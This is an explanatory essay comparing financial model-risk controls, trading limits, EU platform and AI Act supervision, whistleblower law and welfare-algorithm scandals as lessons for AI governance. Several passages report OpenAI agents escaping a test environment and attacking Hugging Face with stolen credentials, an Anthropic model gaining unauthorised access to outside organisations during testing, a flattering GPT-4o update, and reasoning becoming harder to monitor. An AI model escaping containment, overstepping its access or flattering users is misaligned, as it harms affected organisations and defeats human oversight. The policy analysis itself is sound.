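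JPMorgan Chase had a model review group in January 2012, when its investment office adopted a new way of estimating daily trading losses. The new model halved the office's reported risk, from $132 million to $66 million. It relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting, and one calculation divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The office lost more than $6 billion that year. The model made the trades look safer than they were, though it did not cause the losses. The bank's own inquiry found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure from the trading side.

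### New guidance, without generative AI

US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, validation and the comparison with real outcomes, but drops the annual review. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

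The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a large bank's scoring formula but not a language model that replaced the formula, though the bank's general risk management would still apply to the language model. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and said that regulators would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

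PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, without waiting for new guidance. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

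On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that covers generative AI and agents. The OCC calls them "super intelligence", the term for AI in a recent executive order. It suggests classifying each use by the consequences of failure, how much authority the software has and how closely people oversee it. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is practical for a model with no fixed task, because the bank can decide what each copy is allowed to do.

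Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank might write down before using an agent: what the agent is not meant to do, which data and systems it can reach, and when someone should suspend it. The firm notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

### Limits on automated trading

Trading firms need faster controls because their software can send thousands of orders before anyone can review them. Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to check orders before they reach it. The broker's systems must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The broker must generally keep these checks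 under its exclusive control. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The EU's MiFID II, a law on financial markets that took effect in January 2018, and its technical standards regulate each stage of a trading algorithm's use:

| Stage | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Before deployment | Tests kept separate from live trading, and authorisation by a person whom senior management has designated |
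| First live use | Preset limits on the number of securities, the size of orders and positions, and the number of markets |
| Before each order | Limits on price, value and volume, and on the number of messages sent |
| During trading | Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds |
| Emergency | A "kill functionality" that can cancel all unexecuted orders at once |

The checks before each order can be done without judging whether the trade is wise. If the limit is $2 million and the software tries to buy 200,000 shares at $30, the order is worth $6 million and the system rejects it.

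Warnings are less reliable than automatic limits. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the trader could dismiss the remaining warnings, and the other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank about £62 million.

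### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a large American broker that executed orders for other firms' customers. On 1 August 2012 it began using new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme. One of its eight servers still held the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders for the programme reached that server, the old code ran.

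Power Peg split a customer's order into many smaller ones. It was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted them, so Power Peg no longer received the count and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million.

The SEC's order of October 2013 describes the missing controls:

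| Missing control | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|
| A second check of new installations | A technician failed to copy the new code to one server, and no written procedure required anyone to check |
| Testing of leftover code | Knight did not retest Power Peg after moving the counting function |
| A comparison of orders going in and out | Nothing stopped the system from sending far more orders than customers had placed |
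| An automatic limit on the firm's exposure | The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders |
| Usable alerts | The system sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not act on them |
| A plan for emergencies | Staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which made Power Peg run on those too |

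Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, and this was the SEC's first case under it. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, needed a $400 million rescue from investors and later merged with a competitor. It had also installed the new code in stages over several days, but this did not reveal the fault, because the faulty server caused no errors until orders for the new programme arrived.

### What AI developers have adopted

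Many large companies divide responsibility for risk into "three lines". The first runs the business, the second monitors and challenges it, and the third, internal audit, checks both. Jonas Schuett proposed this arrangement for AI developers in *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2023). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, includes a very similar arrangement. Signing the code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

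| Task | Bank under the 2011 guidance | Developer under the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Take responsibility for the risk | The business unit that uses the model | Senior managers, such as the head of research |
| Monitor and challenge | Validators and risk-control staff | A senior manager, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Check that the controls work | Internal audit | A chief audit executive, for example, with support from internal or external auditors |
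| Oversee the whole | The board | A board committee or similar body |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to describe the internal governance practices that put the framework into effect, but does not require a chief risk officer or an internal audit department.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders on whether safeguards are sufficient. The leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 named a Responsible Scaling Officer to whom staff could anonymously report possible violations.

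A committee's power to stop a release matters only if warnings reach it and it takes them seriously. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests and a trial with users looked good. The company gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, then withdrew it within days and later called the decision a mistake. It also said it would treat such behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch in future.

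Releasing a model in stages also catches common problems better than rare ones. A trial that finds no failures, like an auditor's clean tests, can't rule out rare ones. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10 million conversations, a small release with 3.5 million conversations has about a 70 percent chance of producing no such answer. A small release could still reveal a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which affected many conversations.

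Monitoring is also harder for developers than for banks, because a developer rarely learns what a user did with an answer. To monitor agents, developers rely partly on reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something harmful. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, former OpenAI researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor in this way, and urge companies to avoid changes that would worsen the problem.

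### Trading limits for AI agents

Some trading controls suit AI agents well. Suppose a company lets an agent order office supplies from only five suppliers, with a limit of $200 per purchase and $1,000 a day. The agent may buy the wrong things, but it cannot spend more than $1,000 before someone reviews the day's orders. As with Rule 15c3-5, the company should enforce these limits in separate software that the agent cannot change.

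Such limits work because the dollar value of an order is known exactly. An AI developer cannot catch dangerous replies with a limit on size or price, because a reply that helps someone make a weapon may be no longer than a harmless one. The developer can use a second model to score each reply for danger and block those above a cut-off, but the score is a prediction and may be wrong.

A trading algorithm doesn't look for ways around its limits, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from their test environment and used stolen credentials, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A developer therefore has to test whether an agent can get around its limits, as well as whether the limits are set at the right level.

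In both industries, an emergency stop prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. Cancelling Knight's remaining orders would still have left the firm holding billions of dollars in unwanted positions, and a developer that shuts down an agent can't recall data the agent has already stolen. Shutting down a widely used model would also disrupt customers who depend on it. Under the OCC framework, examiners are therefore supposed to consider whether a bank could detect and contain a failure while keeping its critical services running.

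### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Effective challenge, unlike a numerical limit, requires someone to speak up. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

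OpenAI said that the three employees it dismissed had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". ABC News reported that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons.

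The researchers dispute this. Korbak says the company told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he says "talking to METR was my job". In a letter published on 8 October, the three say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation during the work, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies to keep models monitorable. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead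 of OpenAI's short-term interests.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and outside evaluators would get less access if the staff working with them were careless with secrets. But remaining employees cannot learn where the limits are from an accusation without details. Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, OpenAI has weakened internal challenge, even if it had good grounds for dismissing all three.

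The letter went to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. It asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. Later that month, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its "model pause" in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

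### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that these laws leave out AI researchers who fear something dangerous but legal. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

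SB 53 partly fills this gap in California. Since January 2026, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report each month on their response, and brief their directors and officers every quarter.

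The Act also makes retaliation easier to prove, which matters because employers seldom admit to it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

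But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary software engineer who discovers a danger may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments restricted who was eligible and weakened other safeguards. A researcher's warning about a legal but dangerous practice that might kill ten people would also fall short of the Act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

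The three OpenAI researchers worked on safety, so they could probably show that they were covered employees. It would be harder to show that their communications were protected. The Act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate. It does not list METR or rival AI companies.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to violations of the Act itself, covers more people, including contractors and former staff. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would cover substantial dangers to public safety as well as violations of law. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging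 Congress to strengthen the proposals before it.

A developer could settle some of these questions without waiting for Congress. Before an evaluator arrives, the company could write down which documents staff may share, who approves exceptions and how an employee can appeal a refusal. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for such rules. They would also help the company identify exactly which rule an employee had broken.

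## Continuing supervision of platforms and general-purpose models

Companies can relax internal controls that they write themselves, so EU law requires providers of the largest online platforms and the most capable general-purpose models to assess their risks repeatedly. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, question these companies at any time. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 covers the platforms, and the AI Act covers the models. Both laws address systemic risk, or large-scale harm.

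### The yearly cycle for platforms

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Peers (2026) explains that this is about 10 percent of the EU's population. The Commission designated the first 17 platforms and two search engines in April 2023, as Lacourt (2023) reported in *DSA*. Each designated company goes through the following steps:

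| Step | Article | What the law requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | 34 | The platform assesses its systemic risks every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them |
| Mitigate | 35 | It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing its recommender system |
| Audit | 37 | It pays an independent firm to check its compliance every year |
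| Publish | 42 | It publishes the assessment, the measures, the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit |
| Open data | 40 | It gives researchers access to public data, and gives vetted researchers access to some internal data |
| Investigate | 66–72 | The Commission can demand documents, inspect offices and ask for explanations of algorithms |
| Fine | 74 | The Commission can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover |

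A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €2.4 billion, or 6 percent of turnover. The fine for giving the Commission false information can reach 1 percent of turnover.

Article 34 lists four groups of risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm to health, children and well-being. The platform must consider how its recommender system, which chooses what each user sees, contributes to these risks. The platform decides which specific risks to examine within these groups and how to measure them.

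A recommender can cause harm even if every video it shows is acceptable. Suppose 5 percent of the videos in a new user's feed are about dieting. Each time the user watches the dieting videos in a batch to the end, the system raises the odds of showing another by half. After n batches the odds are

(0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 1.5ⁿ.

Dieting then makes up about 29 percent of the feed after five batches and 57 percent after eight. A moderator who checked the videos one at a time would find nothing wrong, so an assessment has to follow what a user sees over time.

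### What the first rounds produced

The first platforms completed their assessments in August 2023, but the public could not read them until November 2024, after the audits were finished. In March 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of advocacy organisations, published an initial analysis. It found that the platforms wrote mainly about harmful content posted by users and much less about risks from their own design. The platforms rarely gave data that would let a reader check whether a safeguard worked, and they showed little sign of having consulted the people affected.

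The audits did not make up for this. In 2025 Daniel Holznagel, a German judge who studies platform law, criticised some auditors for relying on benchmarks that the platforms had set. He also objected that some had declined to assess compliance with duties that the Commission was already investigating. Auditors understandably do not want to contradict the regulator, but those are the duties on which readers most need an independent opinion.

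The Commission has used its powers more forcefully, though slowly. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023, issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed the first DSA fine, €120 million, in December 2025. The fine was for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. These breaches are easier to prove than a bad risk assessment because an official can, for example, open the archive and see what is missing. *The Commission takes the lead*, a review by the law firm Loyens & Loeff written after a second fine, identifies transparency as one enforcement priority and the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks as the other.

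Some cases end in binding commitments. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. The European Commission opened proceedings within weeks, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. In November 2026 the Commission accepted commitments from Meta to reduce the number of clicks needed to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram to two, down from between 11 and 20, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Galdino de Magalhães Santos, 2026).

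### The finding on TikTok's "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced its first direct challenge to how a major platform recommends content. The announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed shows users more of whatever they interact with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The preliminary findings concern both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply. The company disputes the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

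To build their case against TikTok, EU officials obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, so that the case would be about repetition rather than removing content. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm. Officials are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them.

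TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own assessments, but the Commission concluded that it had not analysed them properly. It also found TikTok's remedies ineffective, because refreshing the feed helped only briefly and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The dieting example shows how the effect of a refresh can fade. The refresh returns the share to 5 percent, but if the user and the software behave as before, eight more batches bring it back to 57 percent. A lasting remedy has to change the rule that raises the odds. The Commission therefore suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and give more weight to what users say they want, as Buza and Galdino de Magalhães Santos report.

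This was the Commission's third set of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026, after one on addictive design and another on children's accounts. The Commission had opened the investigation nearly three years earlier, in February 2024, and the finding is still not final.

### The AI Act's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act applies a similar approach to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a group that the law defines partly by training compute. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

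1. **Assess.** It evaluates the model, including by having testers attack it, and assesses systemic risks at EU level.
2. **Mitigate.** It reduces those risks.
3. **Report.** It tells the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, about serious incidents without undue delay.
4. **Secure.** It protects the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion and theft.

Article 55 does not specify which tests a developer must run or how much risk is acceptable. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and one on safety and security that applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

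The safety chapter names four risks that every developer who signs must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer also looks for other risks, then follows much the same steps as in a safety framework. But it must also send the AI Office a report on each model, and generally has to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, though the AI Office can now ask why it chose that level.

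The code expects outside evaluators to test many of these models but allows exceptions, for instance when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The DSA, by contrast, requires every designated platform to be audited every year. The AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators of models need, and published the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

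#### Who signed the code

More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act and must show that its own methods are adequate. Even signatories can disagree about what the code means. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of the code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study found that the measure on dividing these responsibilities most needed clarification, and it supplied a detailed checklist.

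### What the AI Office can demand

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now take increasingly strong steps:

| Power | Article | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | 91 | Ask for the results of a model's cybersecurity tests |
| Evaluate the model | 92 | Test it through an interface or examine its source code, with help from outside experts |
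| Require measures | 93 | Order stronger safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine the developer | 101 | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is the limit whenever 3 percent of turnover is less than that. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, half the maximum under the DSA. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so some older models are not yet fully covered.

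The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The office asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

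The office then focused on OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, and on Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the office judged insufficient. The office asks developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape.

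In November the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question also concerns future incidents, because a developer that can't follow a model's reasoning may miss them.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin in December or January (cited in Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. In September, a spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).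 The Commission has not yet announced any fine, recall or other penalty under these powers.

#### Whether the Act covers models in testing

A formal case would have to settle whether these duties apply before a developer releases a model. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers quoted in the press have therefore questioned whether the Commission can act. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use.

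One way to reconcile the two provisions is to exempt unreleased experimental models but require the developer of a released model to consider how that model was developed. On that reading, the Commission would have a stronger case if the same security weakness also affected models already on sale than if it was confined to a model that no customer could use. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If a court disagreed, the EU would have no rule for the period when a developer knows least about what its new model can do.

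### How the two regimes compare

| | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Services with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Models presumed or designated to have systemic risk |
| How the risks are defined | Four broad groups in the law | Four risks in the code, plus any the developer identifies |
| When the company assesses | Every year and before critical new features | Before release and while the model is in use |
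| Outside check | A compulsory annual audit | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| What the public can read | The full assessment and audit, with confidential parts removed | Under the code, summaries where they help to manage the risks |
| Researchers' access to data | A legal right, under conditions | No comparable right |
| Maximum fine | 6 percent of turnover | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |

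The larger difference is in what the supervisor can observe. TikTok runs its own service, so it can record which videos it showed, in what order, and how long each person watched. The Commission can request those records and compare them with its own tests. TikTok can also test whether a safeguard works by withholding it from some users, though doing so is ethically troubling. Martin writes that an internal review reported by Bloomberg described a control group of about 10 percent of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

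Suppose a developer supplies a general-purpose model to 5,000 companies. One uses it for tutoring, another to answer questions at a pharmacy, and each writes its own instructions for the model. The developer may have the text of some conversations, while others may stay on a customer's servers. Even with the text, it may not know whether a patient followed the advice. The AI Office can test the model as often as it likes, which is an advantage over supervising a platform's feed that depends on each user's history, but it would also need records from the deployer to find out what happened in the pharmacy.

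If the developer has released the model's weights, there may be no central records, because people can run their own copies in private. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, whose developers must still assess and mitigate that risk. A recall would not reach existing copies, whereas TikTok can change its feed for every European user at once.

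A product can fall under both laws. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, well above the DSA threshold. If the Commission treats such a product as a very large search engine, it can use the DSA to examine how the service presents information to Europeans and the AI Act to examine the model's dangerous abilities.

### Companies that define their own risks

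Critics of both regimes object that the supervised company decides what to look for. In *Governing Platforms through Corporate Risk Management* (2025), the legal scholar Rachel Griffin argues that this approach treats political disputes as technical problems and lets companies frame them in ways that suit their business. For example, there is no purely technical answer to how much sad content a teenager should see. The first DSA assessments fit her argument, since platforms said more about their users' behaviour than about their own designs.

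The objection is stronger for frontier models because outsiders see less of them. In November 2026, The Future Society and other organisations complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. Verification would require staff and computers as well as legal powers, and Uuk reports that the Commission already faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

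Defenders can answer that nobody knew enough in 2022 to write a good fixed rule for recommender systems, and that supervisors learn from each round. Selbst argues similarly that regulators can learn something even from evasive impact assessments, and the TikTok case gives this some support. The company recorded part of the problem in its own assessments, and the Commission used its powers to examine what they left out. Officials also say that the investigation directly inspired a provision in the proposed KIDS Act of September 2026, which would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals to recommend content to children. In that case, supervision led to a specific proposed rule that legislators could not easily have written beforehand. The Commission is also revising its 2024 guidelines on risks to elections.

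But this learning took more than three years from TikTok's first assessment, and the finding could still fail. Frontier developers release several models in that time, so the AI Office could finish studying a model after its developer has withdrawn it. The office would learn faster if every developer had to report some of the same measurements in every round, such as how many hours skilled attackers needed to defeat the safeguards. It could then see within months whether protection was improving, and a developer that chose a convenient definition of risk would still have to report those measurements.

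## Incident reports, penalties and remedies after harm

Audits and supervisors will miss some faults. Once a system has harmed people, someone has to stop it, compensate the victims and warn others who run similar systems. In Australia and the Netherlands, governments pursued people for false or excessive welfare debts for years before taking these steps.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's welfare agency ran from 2015 to 2019. The agency compared the earnings people had declared while on benefits with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. The benefit depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, which an annual figure cannot show. If the person didn't supply payslips, the system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned this average every fortnight.

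Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost his job, and received the full benefit of A$530 a fortnight for the other half. Under rules close to those of 2016, the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$100 and A$250 a fortnight, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. The system would calculate:

- average income: 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight;
- reduction in benefit: (150 × 0.5) + (750 × 0.6) = A$525 a fortnight;
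- debt: 525 × 13 = A$6,825.

He owed nothing, because he had no earnings in any fortnight when he received the benefit. To prove this, he might need payslips from several years earlier. Under the older procedure, the agency's staff had often asked employers for those records.

People who had received these demands began comparing them online in late 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the government did not appeal and continued the scheme. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato brought with help from Victoria Legal Aid. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be unlawful.

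The government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It cancelled the debts and refunded the A$751 million it had collected. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The tribunal had corrected individual debts, but the government kept using the formula that produced them until a public court case stopped it.

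### The Dutch benefits scandal and SyRI

The Dutch tax authority paid part of parents' childcare costs and checked later whether they had been entitled to the money. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications an official should examine. Its factors included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that when an application received a high risk score, officials got no explanation of what had caused it.

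The model selected families for review but did not decide whether they had committed fraud. The authority also found many of its targets in other ways, such as by investigating everyone who used a particular childcare agency. Being selected was dangerous because the authority read the law as requiring parents to repay everything they had received, even for a small mistake. A mother who had received €12,000 and failed to pay €200 of her own share could have to repay it all. An official reviewed each file, but that did not protect parents from such a harsh rule.

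Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, challenged the decisions for years, and the newspaper *Trouw*, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament exposed the pattern. A parliamentary inquiry called the treatment of the parents an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. It promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent. Early estimates put their number at about 26,000, but by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000. The data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million, though the money stayed in the public sector.

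In February 2020, a Dutch court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a system that linked government records on work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check whether the system discriminated or whether its intrusion into private life was justified. The court held that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the system was so opaque.

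The claimants, several civil society groups and two well-known writers, did not have to show that SyRI had falsely accused anyone. This makes the judgment useful against a secret system whose victims don't know it affected them. The same argument could stop a welfare office from using a general-purpose model it cannot explain. It would be hard to use against the model's developer, because the case was about the state's duty to respect privacy.

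### Compensation and deletion orders

People harmed by private companies' algorithms rely mainly on discrimination and consumer law. iTutorGroup, which hired online tutors, used software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered this by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. In 2023 the company paid $365,000 to settle a case covering more than 200 applicants. Few rejected applicants could prove discrimination so easily, because most systems do not have such a simple rule.

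The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for individual victims to sue. It has also obtained orders that require companies to delete models as well as data:

| Company | Conduct the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021), a photo app | It misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | The photos, and face recognition models built with users' photos |
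| WW and Kurbo (2022), a diet app for children | It collected data from children as young as eight without proper parental consent | The data, and any algorithms built with it |
| Rite Aid (2023), a pharmacy chain | Its face recognition software wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images, and models built from them |

WW also paid $1.5 million, and Rite Aid cannot use face recognition for security for five years. Deleting the model matters because it may be worth more than the data, and a company that kept it would still profit from its violation after erasing every photo.

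These orders suit a small model built from one collection of data. Suppose instead that a general-purpose model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 150 million of them, or 0.001 percent, came from an unlawful source. Those tokens helped adjust the same weights as all the others, so the developer can't cut out their influence. The developer could retrain the whole model at great expense, or use "unlearning", which trains a model to behave as though it had never seen certain material. But researchers have often recovered material that a model had supposedly unlearned.

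Deletion would also harm people who had done nothing wrong. If 5,000 businesses had built products on the model, all of them would have to switch to another. Customers' adapted versions would still contain most of the original weights, and smaller models trained on the original model's answers would retain some of what it had learned. If the developer had published the weights, the order would remove the developer's copies but not those held by others.

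Courts and regulators are therefore likely to look for other remedies, such as payment or a requirement to leave the data out of the next model. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors about $1.5 billion over pirated books and to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy its models. A deletion order is more practical against a company that adapts a general-purpose model. An employer that fine-tuned such a model on unlawfully collected job applications could delete its own version without affecting anyone else's.

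### Reporting in aviation and medicine

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood a landing instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not punish someone for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days. Airlines must separately notify accident investigators of crashes and certain serious failures.

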